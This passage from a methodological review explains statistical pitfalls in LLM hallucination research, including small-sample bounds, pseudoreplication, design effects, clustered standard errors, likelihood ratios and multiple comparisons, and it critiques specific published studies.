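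The 75% for repeating the prompt casts doubt on the judge. This method resends the same prompt until two successive answers are similar enough, then returns the last one. The judge compares that answer with the first. Both come from the same prompt, so this is close to a same-against-same comparison, and "better" and "worse" should be about equally common. The split was 75 to 7, far too uneven to be chance.

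Stopping when two answers agree might favour more typical answers, which could be somewhat better. But the judge may also have known which answer was which. Freeman and colleagues randomised the order of the two answers, yet they quote a judge's comment from another comparison that refers to "the Method response". If the judge rated an answer as better 75% of the time when it was little more than a second attempt, then 77% for the glossary and 80% for the specialised agents are weak evidence that those methods work.

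Freeman and colleagues call the fact-extraction method "net negative" because it was worse in 41 runs and better in 34. Ignoring ties, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time if neither response tended to be better. Revising the method to give the model the original prompt along with the extracted facts probably did improve the verdicts on this project plan. "Better" verdicts rose from 34 of 100 to 8 of 10 in the ten-run check, and Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.006.

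The other changes could easily be due to chance. If the specialised agents still had an 80% chance of a "better" verdict, they would get ten out of ten about 11% of the time. The glossary fell from 77% to 60%, but a method with a 77% chance would get six or fewer out of ten about 18% of the time.

Freeman and colleagues say that a stronger test would vary the tasks. Testing 100 different air-conditioning faults once each would have taken no more calls than testing the same fault 100 times.

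### One response to each question

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) instead collected only one response per model for each question. Four small open-weight models each answered 50 questions in each of three subject areas, giving 600 responses, which Cherif used to compare six hallucination detectors. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.688, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Some of the detectors generate five more answers to each question and measure how well the answers agree. Those repeats help a detector judge one response, but they don't show how much the benchmark's results would change if someone ran it again.

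Cherif gives bootstrap confidence intervals for that uncertainty. A bootstrap draws many new samples, with replacement, from the collected results, recalculates the score for each sample and uses the spread of the scores as the interval. When every question has its own random draw, the differences between questions reflect both B and W, so the interval can cover both the choice of questions and ordinary sampling noise.

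A confidence interval can't account for the effects of anything that stayed the same throughout the experiment, such as the prompt wording, temperature, software and labelling method. A second complete run with a new seed would test whether the intervals are wide enough for sampling noise. Testing the other factors would mean changing them one at a time.

Bootstrapping also can't make up for a shortage of hallucinations. Cherif reports that hallucination rates differed by a factor of 37 between the subject areas. Since the highest rate can't exceed 100%, the lowest was at most 2.7%. If these rates combine all four models, at most five of the 200 responses in the lowest-rate area were hallucinations. A detector's AUROC in that area depends on how it scored those few hallucinations, and resampling them can't show how it would score others.

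## Small samples and observations that are not independent

If a model invents something in three out of three generations from one prompt, its measured hallucination rate is 100%, but its true rate for that prompt could be below 50%. The uncertainty is greater if the three outputs are not independent.

### Exact bounds for small counts

If each generation has an independent probability h of containing a hallucination, the probability of three out of three is h³. The lower bound with 95% one-sided confidence is the value of h that would give this result only 5% of the time:

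h³ = 0.05, so h = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 37%.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound when no generation contains a hallucination. If none of three generations contains one, the true rate could be as high as 63%.

| Generations (n) | All hallucinated: true rate at least | None hallucinated: true rate at most | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% | 30% |
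| 30 | 90% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 97% | 3.0% | 3% |

The last column gives a shortcut for when no hallucinations were observed. The exact bound h is the solution to (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − h) ≈ −3, and for small h, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, so h ≈ 3/n. The shortcut works well from about 30 generations upwards, but for three it gives a bound of 100%, which is useless.

For mixed results, the calculation adds the probabilities of every outcome with at least as many hallucinations as were observed. Four hallucinations out of five give a lower bound of 34%, and two out of three give 14%.

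### Why the usual interval fails

The usual formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. With three hallucinations out of three, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling three hallucinated outputs can only give hallucinated outputs.

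Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this happens in practice on a test with 20 questions. The formula can also give impossible values. These are the 95% intervals for one hallucination in 20 answers:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.2% to 23.8% |

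The negative lower limit is obviously wrong, but the upper limit is the more serious problem because a reader would think it ruled out a rate of 20%, which the other three methods all allow.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for small tests because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary.

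The Bayesian interval depends on a prior, an assumption made before the experiment about which rates are plausible. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, and find that the resulting interval usually performs at least as well as the standard formula, even when that assumption is wrong. But the prior strongly affects results from very small samples. After three hallucinations out of three, the uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the rate is above 47%, while the exact lower bound is 37%. The exact bound is safer here because it needs no prior.

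### How many generations a comparison needs

Comparing two prompts takes far more data than showing that a hallucination can occur. If two prompts have true rates h₁ and h₂ and the generations are all independent, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires roughly

n = 7.85 × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₂ − h₁)²

generations for each prompt. For a rise from 10% to 20%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 196. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, needs about 220.

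| Rise in hallucination rate | Generations per prompt |
|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 683 |
| 10% to 20% | 196 |
| 10% to 30% | 59 |
| 10% to 50% | 17 |

A study with 30 generations per prompt would detect a rise in the hallucination rate from 10% to 20% only about 19% of the time. With samples this small, a difference must be roughly 18 points or more to reach significance, so any study that detected the 10-point rise would exaggerate it. Readers who saw only the significant studies would think the effect was about twice its real size.

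*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) generalizes the formula to allow for paired questions and repeated answers. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. Many studies of hallucination-inducing prompts use far fewer, though they often look for larger effects.

### Pseudoreplication

These calculations assume that the observations are independent. Copying every row of a spreadsheet three times would quadruple the number of rows and halve the calculated standard error without adding any information. Pseudoreplication, or treating repeated measurements as independent, has a similar effect.

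*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, a 2026 paper on models' internal states, warns that treating 64 overlapping subsamples of the same data as independent pushes p-values far below 0.05. In hallucination studies, the dependent observations are more often claims from the same answer, answers to the same prompt, or repeated scores of the same response.

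The right unit to count depends on the claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that answers from separate new chats may be independent draws from one model's outputs, but they are not like answers from separate people. One hundred such answers to one prompt can therefore support a claim about how that model responds to that prompt. A claim about a type of prompt needs many prompts of that type, and a claim about language models in general needs many models.

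*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats each prompt, all its paraphrases and every output from them as a single unit. In one of its measurements, counting each row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

### Counting tokens and counting prompts

Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, measured how much the choice of unit of analysis can matter, using the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Korun had earlier proposed three types of hallucination, each with a different geometric signature in the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent tokens in a model.

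To test this, Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type:

- **weak context**, such as "It is";
- **ambiguous context**, such as "The bank announced record levels of", where the bank could belong to a river;
- **unfamiliar combinations**, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene".

GPT-2 continued each prompt for 60 tokens at temperature 1, which gave 900 tokens per type. Korun then repeated this with 20 random seeds, using the same 45 prompts each time.

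Korun ran two versions of the experiment. The static version used the fixed vector that GPT-2 stores for each generated token. The contextual version used the model's internal state, recorded from its last layer as it generated each token. In both, Korun compared the length of the vectors and their similarity to clusters of other vectors.

Tokens from one output are not independent, because each depends on the text before it. In one sample, GPT-2 continued "It is" with a passage about money from Thai crocodile feed, and that subject affected many of the tokens that followed. For the main tests, Korun therefore averaged over the 60 tokens for each prompt and compared the 15 averages for one type with the 15 for another. For comparison, Korun also ran tests that treated all 900 tokens per type as independent.

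In the contextual experiment, the token tests reached significance 4 to 16 times as often as the prompt tests. The gap was largest when ambiguous prompts were compared with unfamiliar combinations on each vector's similarity to its nearest cluster. There, the token test was significant in 16 of the 20 runs and the prompt test in one. Chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 on average, so a study that counted tokens would probably have reported an effect that wasn't there.

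Korun suggests that other researchers should expect a similar inflation of 4 to 16 times, but this is doubtful because the ratio depends on the length of the outputs, the number of prompts and how strongly the tokens are correlated. The figure of 16 also depends on a single significant run in the prompt test, and would have been 8 if there had been two. The ratio describes how often tests reach significance, not how large the effects are.

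### What "significant in 18 of 20 runs" means

Korun's strongest finding, from the static experiment, was that tokens generated after unfamiliar combinations had longer vectors (3.22 on average) than tokens generated after ambiguous prompts (3.11). The prompt test was significant in 18 of 20 runs, and in 14 after a Holm correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between unfamiliar combinations and prompts with weak context was significant in 13 runs, and in 11 after correction.

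All 20 runs used the same prompts, so the 18 that reproduced the result show only that it doesn't depend much on the random seed. They are not 18 independent replications.

Suppose the type of prompt had no effect on vector length, but individual prompts did. By chance, one group of 15 might include more prompts that lead to rare words, and every run would use the same prompts. If the differences between prompts were much larger than the random variation between runs, about one such experiment in 20 would give a significant result in nearly every run, and the others in hardly any. Eighteen significant runs could therefore come from one unlucky choice of prompts.

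Because all 20 runs use the same 30 prompts, together they provide about as much evidence that the result would hold for new prompts as one comparison of 15 prompts with 15 others. Averaging each prompt's results over the 20 runs and then testing once would give a single p-value for that evidence. A real replication would need new prompts.

A confounder also affects this result. As Korun acknowledges, the prompts with unfamiliar combinations contain rare or invented words, so their effect may come from the words rather than the combinations. A matched control could put equally rare words into combinations that GPT-2 had seen in training.

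### Korun's negative results and limits

Most of the predicted differences did not appear. Prompts with weak and ambiguous context did not differ reliably on any measure; at most 3 of 20 runs were significant. When Korun used the predicted signatures to classify tokens, 29.5% fell into the intended category in the static experiment and 18.5% in the contextual one. Korun takes 33% as the chance level, although nearly half of the contextual tokens did not fit any category.

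In the contextual experiment, unfamiliar combinations gave the shortest vectors in 19 of 20 runs, about 3% shorter than the others. The difference was significant in only four runs when compared with weak context and three when compared with ambiguous context. Korun reasonably concludes that 15 prompts per type were too few, and estimates that at least 30 would be needed for an 80% chance of a significant result.

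Thirty prompts per type would probably not be enough. At the median effect size, if one prompt is picked at random from each group, the unfamiliar combination has the shorter average vector about 64% of the time. By the standard approximation for this test, 30 prompts per type give only about a 46% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and an 80% chance would require about 67 per type.

Korun lists several other limits. The study covers one small model and only its last layer. The contextual categories were calibrated on just 25 prompts, and Korun did not test how a different calibration would change the results or systematically analyse how the outputs moved between clusters. Most importantly for hallucination research, nobody labelled the outputs as true, false or unsupported, so the experiment compares types of prompt that should cause hallucinations without confirming that they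 did.

### The design effect

Grouped observations usually contain more information than the number of groups but less than the number of observations. Leslie Kish's design effect, from survey research, shows where they fall between the two. If n observations come in equal groups of m, and the correlation between observations in the same group is ρ, they are worth about

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

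independent observations. The denominator is the design effect. If ρ is 0, all n observations count in full. If ρ is 1, each group counts as a single observation.

Even a weak correlation within large groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size. With 15 prompts, 60 tokens per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between tokens from the same prompt, the effective sample size is 900 / (1 + 59 × 0.1), or about 130 independent tokens.

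For repeated runs, ρ is the between-item share of the total variance, B / (B + W). In the earlier example with B = 0.15 and W = 0.06, ρ is 0.71, so the 500 answers from ten runs of each of 50 items provide about as much information as 67 independent answers.

### Clustered standard errors

Researchers can also estimate the effect of grouping directly from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term to the usual variance:

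clustered SE² = usual SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different observations i and j in the same group. If two scores from one group are both above average or both below it, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive, which increases the standard error. For repeated answers to the same question, Miller recommends the simpler method of averaging the scores for each question and calculating the standard error from those averages.

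He compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 maths problems into ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, so the test's 2,500 questions provide about as much information as 700 independent ones.

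Published error bars often don't account for dependence between observations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time. The paper avoids one cause of this underestimate by resampling whole questions in its bootstrap, so that all paraphrases of a question stay together.

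### When there are too few groups

Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. It puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when a study treats 11 to 20 models as its groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals based on the normal distribution were too narrow in small samples.

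Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of non-independence using maths questions made from templates, where variants of one template differ in details such as names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score across repeated draws was 2.7 points when 100 questions came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by Kish's formula the second set gave only about as much information as 13 independent questions.

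The usual 95% interval had almost the same width in both designs, but with the ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates raised this to 85%, which was still below 95% because there were only ten templates to resample.

Qiu estimated the correlation from a separate set of questions and used it to widen the usual interval, which gave 93% coverage. A hallucination study could take such an estimate from earlier results on the same test, but shouldn't take it from a different kind of test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, the typical correlation between tasks from the same software repository was only about 0.04.

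### Fifteen scores from three responses

The sample sizes in Sato's tarot experiment also include repeated scores of the same responses. For each model, o3 scored five times each of the three responses to the fusion prompt and the two responses to its control. Sato reports these as n = 15 and n = 10.

His methods section gives n = 10 for the figure that compares the prompts, but the caption gives 15 and 10. The supplement confirms the caption's numbers, listing 15 fusion scores and 10 control scores for each model. Rerunning his one-sided test on all 25 of GPT-4o's scores also reproduces the reported p-value of about 0.0007.

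Repeated scores of one response measure the scorer's consistency, but not how much the model's responses vary. If the correlation between scores of the same response is 0.9, the 15 fusion scores are equivalent to 15 / (1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 3.3, independent observations, and the 10 control scores are equivalent to about 2.2.

GPT-4o's fusion scores have a correlation of about 0.86. The estimates are lower for o3 (0.39) and DeepSeek (0.34) and close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Less correlated scores would provide more independent information, but three responses are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. Averaging the five scores for each response and treating each response as one observation is safer.

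An exact permutation test can then compare the prompts. If the prompt made no difference, every pair of the five responses would be equally likely to be the control pair. There are ten such pairs, and only one has the two lowest scores, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/10, however large the difference between the prompts.

| Model | Reported p-value | Permutation test on responses | Welch's t-test on responses |
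|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0007 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| o3 | 0.00005 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek | 0.000000000000004 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The last column shows the results of applying the kind of test Sato used to the average score of each response. This test can give smaller p-values than the permutation test because it assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution. Two or three responses per prompt are too few to check that assumption.

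A real difference between the two prompts is still likely for DeepSeek, whose fusion responses averaged 7.4, 8.4 and 7.4 and whose control responses averaged 3.2 and 3.0. The evidence for GPT-4o is weak. Its fusion responses averaged 7.0, 6.6 and 3.0, and the lowest of these is below a control response that averaged 4.0. The fusion prompt did score higher in all five models that Sato compared, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if each model were equally likely to score higher on either prompt. But the five results are not independent, because some of the models come from the same company and all the scores come from the same scorer.

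With the same 25 scores per model, Sato could have scored 13 fusion responses and 12 control responses once each. The lowest possible p-value in the permutation test would then have been about one in five million, which is low enough to show a difference between these two prompts. For a claim about fusing incompatible ideas in general, each matched pair of prompts counts as one observation. A one-sided sign test would need at least five pairs to give a p-value below 0.05, even if every pair showed a difference in the same direction.

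## Whether recurring structure is evidence of a prompt effect

Some studies make claims about the form of a model's inventions rather than their number. One such claim is structural reproducibility, which means that outputs keep the same form across generations even when the details differ. For example, a model asked for legal precedents might invent a different court case each time but always supply two surnames, a court, a year and a quotation from the judge.

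A researcher who attributes a structure to a prompt has to show that the structure recurs and that it appears less often without the prompt.

### Fixing the pattern before looking for it

Any small set of texts has something in common. Suppose there are 40 features an output can have, such as a numbered list, an apology or a page number, and each appears independently in half of all outputs. On average, five of them will appear in all of the first three outputs (40 × 1/8), and there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will. A researcher who reads the outputs before deciding which pattern to look for is therefore almost certain to find one.

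It is safer to write the coding rule, which states what counts as an instance of the pattern, before generating the outputs. *Vibe to Code* (Sato, 2026; a different Sato from the tarot study) gives a good example of such a rule. It examined how five expert designers worked with an AI design tool, and its codebook gives each category a definition, examples that qualify and examples that don't. Two people then coded 34 exchanges independently.

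One category was whether the designer felt that the output had the wrong meaning or tone. Both coders said yes for 20 exchanges and no for 11, so they agreed on 31 of 34, or 91%. Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. The first coder said yes 21 times and the second 22 times, so coders assigning labels at random in those proportions would have agreed on (21 × 22 + 13 × 12) / 34², or 53%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders used:

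kappa = (0.91 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.81

A high kappa shows that two people can apply a rule in the same way, but they could do this even if the rule had been fitted to the data. Sato separated complaints about tone from complaints about layout after reading the first designer's responses, which were among the 34 exchanges coded. That is normal in exploratory research. To confirm a pattern, a researcher can develop the rule on one batch of outputs, then code only a new batch with it. The coders should work blind, like any scorer.

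The rule must also be able to give a negative answer. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) found that one of its own rules could not. The rule was meant to show how many repeated runs a measurement needed to settle, meaning that its running average stayed close to the average of all the runs. The two averages are identical after the last run, so every measurement eventually passed, and in 48 of 98 cases it passed only then.

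The definition of "close" was also ambiguous. Of the 98 cases, 50 settled before the last run if it meant within 0.05 of a unit, and 80 did if it meant within 5% of the average.

### Measuring how alike two outputs are

The simplest measure of shared structure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of elements that two outputs share by the number that appear in either. If one invented case has parties, a court, a year and a quotation, and another has parties, a year and a page number, they share two elements out of five, so the index is 0.4.

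The Jaccard index ignores order. If one output gives parties, court, year and quotation, and another gives court, parties, year and quotation, their index is 1. To include order, a researcher can treat each output as a graph, with the elements as points and an arrow from each element to the next. Each of these outputs has three arrows. They share only the arrow from year to quotation, out of five different arrows in total, so the Jaccard index for arrows is 0.2. Graph edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. Here the distance is four, because two arrows have to be removed and two added.

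Whether outputs look reproducible can depend on the measure. Sarkar asked 11 models to list the structural parts of 19 real prompts, with three runs each. Two lists from the same model and prompt had an average Jaccard index of only 0.22. Naming could explain some of the disagreement, since one run might call a part "SECTION_WHEN_TO_USE" and another "RULE:WHEN_TO_USE". Removing the prefixes and standardising the separators raised the average only to 0.25, although this wouldn't catch synonyms. The models agreed much better on the number of parts, averaging 0.70 on a scale where 1 means the same number.

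Interpreting a Jaccard index also requires knowing the value expected by chance. If each possible element appears independently in 80% of outputs, two outputs will share about 0.8² / (1 − 0.2²), or 67%, of the elements that appear in at least one of them. An index of 0.67 would then show only that the elements are common.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, gave the same 200 hallucination-inducing prompts to five models. An AI judge scored the responses from 0 to 100, and each model scored at least 80 on between 107 and 114 prompts. These sets of prompts overlapped by 40% to 47% for any two models, compared with 37% to 40% for sets of the same size chosen at random. Twenty prompts scored at least 80 on all five models, when about 11 would be expected by chance. The models probably share some weakness, but much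 less than the raw overlap suggests.

In a prompt experiment, outputs from a neutral prompt show how much structure recurs by chance. If the tested prompt imposes a form, its outputs should resemble one another more than they resemble the neutral outputs. A permutation test on the prompt labels can check this. The test should shuffle labels between whole outputs, not pairs of outputs, because ten outputs make 45 pairs but are still only ten observations.

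### What recurred in three studies

Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, studied software packages that models invent when they write code. They took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented package came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models keep inventing.

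Spracklen and colleagues selected prompts that had already produced an invented package, which made sense because they wanted to know whether an invention, once seen, would return. But this selection makes recurrence look more common than it would be across all prompts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, 100 always produce the same invented package and the other 900 do so 10% of the time. A first run would produce about 190 inventions, 100 from the first group and 90 from the second. More than half of the selected prompts would then repeat their invention every time, although only 10% of all prompts do.

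The prompts were ordinary requests for code, so a hallucination can recur in ten out of ten runs without unusual wording to cause it.

Sarkar measured structural reproducibility more directly, though not for hallucinations. In the main experiment, eight models converted prompts into lists of rules and conditions. Most of this structure was already marked in the prompts, so the models mainly had to copy it. The average Jaccard index between repeated runs still ranged from 0.39 for the least stable model to 0.96 for the most stable. Only 35 of the 127 model-prompt combinations (28%) gave the same set of parts every time.

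Sarkar then tested the model ranking by repeatedly resampling the prompts. The least stable model, OpenAI's gpt-oss:120b, stayed last in 99% of the resamples, and the next least stable kept its place in 86%. The top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four each did so in 27% to 48%. The first-place model had results for three prompts, compared with 22 for the runner-up.

Sarkar had to decide which measurements to keep, because some combinations had been measured more than once. Two reasonable rules gave different results for four of the eight models, and the share of perfectly repeated combinations was 28% under one rule and 20% under the other. The audit therefore supports a claim about which models are least stable, but not the full ranking.

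Lee and colleagues found that averages can stay stable across runs while the underlying structure changes. In their procedure, an editor model repeatedly rewrites a question about a supplied text to make a target model hallucinate. They ran it three times on 200 questions with each of two sets of models. The average hallucination score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 2.8 points on the 100-point scale. But the editor used the same combination of rewriting strategies in all three runs for only 43% to 55% of the questions, depending on the models and the type of hallucination.

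Lee and colleagues describe this variation as limited. Whether 43% to 55% is high depends on how often the combinations would match if the editor's changes didn't depend on the question. Another of their tests gives a rough idea of that rate. They asked one of the editors, Mistral-7B, for 200 rewrites without showing it any responses or scores. It shortened the prompt by at least a fifth in 83.5% of the rewrites and removed instructions to avoid unsupported claims in 79.5%.

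If the editor used those two strategies at those rates for every question, and chose each independently of the other, three runs would use the same combination about 30% of the time. If the two strategies appeared together as often as those rates allow, the figure would be 51%. With Mistral-7B as the editor, the observed figures were 43% for one type of hallucination and 55% for the other. The editor's general habits could therefore explain much of the recurrence. These estimates are approximate because they leave out four rarer strategies and use rates from a different set of questions.

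The test without feedback is a useful negative control because it shows that the editor arrives at its two most common strategies even without the judge's scores. But the editor was still instructed to write prompts that would cause hallucinations. Asking it only to reword each prompt would show whether it shortens everything it rewrites. The settings may also contribute to the shortening, because Lee and colleagues limited the editor's output to 256 tokens. If that limit applied to the whole prompt, any prompt of more than 320 tokens would have to shrink by more than a fifth.

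### Errors that recur

Recurrence is not evidence of truth either. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the model gave a temperature for cooking potatoes that the supplied recipe didn't contain. When they sampled more answers to the same prompt, the answers converged on the same invented range. In another example, sampled answers repeatedly linked a study of garnet growth to climate change, a link the study did not support.

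In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan and colleagues (2025) call these "self-consistent errors". They found that larger models made fewer errors that change from run to run, but that self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became more so. All four types of error detector they tested had difficulty with self-consistent errors. Asking twice and abstaining when the answers differ would also miss them.

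Sarkar compared the models' lists with the structure marked in the prompts to check whether stable lists were also accurate. Mistral-large-3 was slightly more stable than the much smaller Ministral-3, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80 against 0.77, but it recovered only 84% of the marked parts, while Ministral-3 recovered 94%. Stability and accuracy tended to go together across the seven models, but the correlation was no longer statistically significant without gpt-oss:120b, which was the worst on both.

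### The likelihood ratio

Once a researcher has shown that a pattern recurs, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly it supports the supposed cause:

likelihood ratio = probability of the pattern if the cause is at work / probability of the pattern if it is not

By Bayes' theorem, seeing the pattern multiplies the odds that the cause is at work by the ratio of the pattern's frequency in target runs to its frequency in neutral runs. If the pattern appears in 95% of target runs and 90% of neutral runs, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. A researcher who gave the cause a 20% chance before the run should raise that to about 21%.

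*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) uses the same two percentages in a hypothetical example about reconstructing what people see from their brain activity. Modern image generators produce realistic pictures even when the brain data contribute almost nothing, so a realistic picture is hardly any evidence that the reconstruction worked.

The table shows how quickly the evidence grows or disappears as the neutral rate changes. The pattern appears in 95% of target runs throughout.

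| Rate under neutral prompts | Odds multiplied by, for each run with the pattern | After five runs with the pattern | For each run without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 1.36 | 4.6 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 25 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 77,000 | 0.06 |

If the pattern appears in 90% of runs with a neutral prompt, one run without it halves the odds of a prompt effect, which cancels out about 13 runs with it. Even if the effect were real, it would typically take about 180 runs to multiply those odds by 20.

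These figures assume that the researcher knows both rates exactly and that the runs are independent. Runs of one prompt are correlated if the claim is about a whole class of prompts. Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate that 1,000 positive results with a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

### Phantom evidence

Repeated patterns impress people more than they should, and Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest a reason. An observer imagines a vast number of possible outputs and thinks it remarkable that the model produced this one. But the model may only ever produce a few kinds of output. They call the resulting overestimate phantom evidence and define it as

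phantom evidence = log(N × probability of the pattern if the cause is absent),

where N is the number of equally likely possibilities that the observer imagines.

In the main illustration, N is a million, a genuine result looks convincing 90% of the time, and the model produces something equally convincing one time in 50 when the cause is absent. The observer believes the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by one in a million, or 900,000. The actual ratio is 0.9 divided by one in 50, or 45, so the observer has overestimated it by a factor of 20,000, or about 4.3 orders of magnitude.

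If a model adds docket numbers and footnotes whenever someone asks for a precedent, finding them in an invented court case provides no evidence about the prompt, even though they make the invention seem less likely to be an accident.

Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference and that N depends on what the observer assumes. An experimenter doesn't need N, because they can measure how often the pattern appears under neutral prompts instead of guessing.

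A more demanding test can also make a result stronger evidence. In the brain-imaging example, Kamitani and Shirakawa replace "Does it look realistic?" with "Does it identify the right picture among 100?" A genuine reconstruction might pass this test 90% of the time and a false one 1% of the time, so a genuine one would be 90 times as likely to pass.

A similar test would work for prompts. The researcher reduces each output to its skeleton, such as its headings and the order of its elements, so that the coder can't recognise the topic from the wording. The coder then sees one skeleton from the target prompt and three from neutral prompts, and tries to pick the target's. A coder who can't tell them apart will be right 25% of the time, and would get eight or more out of ten right in only about one in 2,400 sets of ten.

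### Why the same forms appear without the prompt

Neutral rates can be high because language models often give similar answers even to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 responses from each, using settings that encourage variety. The responses fell into two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

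A researcher who had tested only an emotional prompt might have found rivers in nearly every output and concluded that emotion makes models write about flowing water. Agreement between several models wouldn't justify that conclusion, since the models also resemble one another. Conventions in the subject matter also produce recurring structure. A scientific reference normally has authors, a title, a journal and a year, so an invented one will usually have all four, in much the same order, under any prompt.

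### Three out of three against none out of three

Suppose a pattern appears in all three target runs and none of three neutral runs. If the prompt made no difference, the three runs with the pattern would be equally likely to be any three of the six. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six, and only one puts all three under the target prompt, so Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. The two-sided value is 0.10.

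This is the strongest result possible with six runs. If the pattern had also appeared in one neutral run, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.20. With five runs per prompt, a pattern that appeared in every run of one prompt and no run of the other would give a p-value of 1/252, or about 0.004.

The three neutral runs are also too few to estimate the neutral rate precisely. It could still be as high as 63% by the exact bound for small counts. At that rate, three target runs with the pattern would multiply the odds of a prompt effect by at most 4.

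The p-value of 0.05 is valid only if the researcher chose the pattern beforehand. The 40 features in the earlier example would give 40 chances of a clean split. If each feature appears in half of all outputs whatever the prompt, a given feature has a 1/64 chance of appearing in all three target runs and no neutral run. At least one of the 40 would do so about 47% of the time.

### Counting the looks

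Every additional prompt, model or feature that a researcher examines is another opportunity to find something by chance. If a pattern has a probability γ of appearing in one look when the cause is absent, the probability that it appears at least once in m independent looks is

1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ.

If a pattern has a 2% chance of appearing in each of 20 independent looks, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. After 35 looks, it is more likely than not to have appeared. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's illustration, 20 looks reduce the likelihood ratio from 45 to 2.7.

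Extra looks are so easy to take in a chat interface that researchers may not notice them. Someone who tries 20 versions of a prompt and publishes the most striking conversation has taken at least 20 looks, even if each took only a minute.

If the number of looks is known, a Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number. For 20 looks, the usual 0.05 becomes 0.0025. A clean split would then need at least six runs per prompt to be significant, since the smallest one-sided p-value possible with five is about 0.004.

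Researchers often can't reconstruct how many looks they took at the data, because the count includes patterns they would have reported if they had turned up. Preregistration avoids this problem. Before collecting data, the researcher deposits a dated plan listing the prompts, model, settings, coding rule, number of runs and statistical test. The researcher should also include what result would count against the claim.

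Exploration is still useful if the researcher follows it with a fresh test. After finding a pattern in one of 20 looks, the researcher can keep the rule unchanged and test it once on new generations. If the pattern arose by chance, it has only a 2% chance of appearing again. The probability of being misled at both stages is 33% × 2%, or less than 1%.

Another option is to run a negative control on the whole search. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that a control covering only the model's output misses the effect of choosing the best result. A colleague could search several batches of neutral outputs, following the same instructions to look for striking structures and report the best one. If the colleague finds equally impressive structures in most of the batches, the original discovery is weak evidence of a prompt effect.

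### The False-Correction Loop

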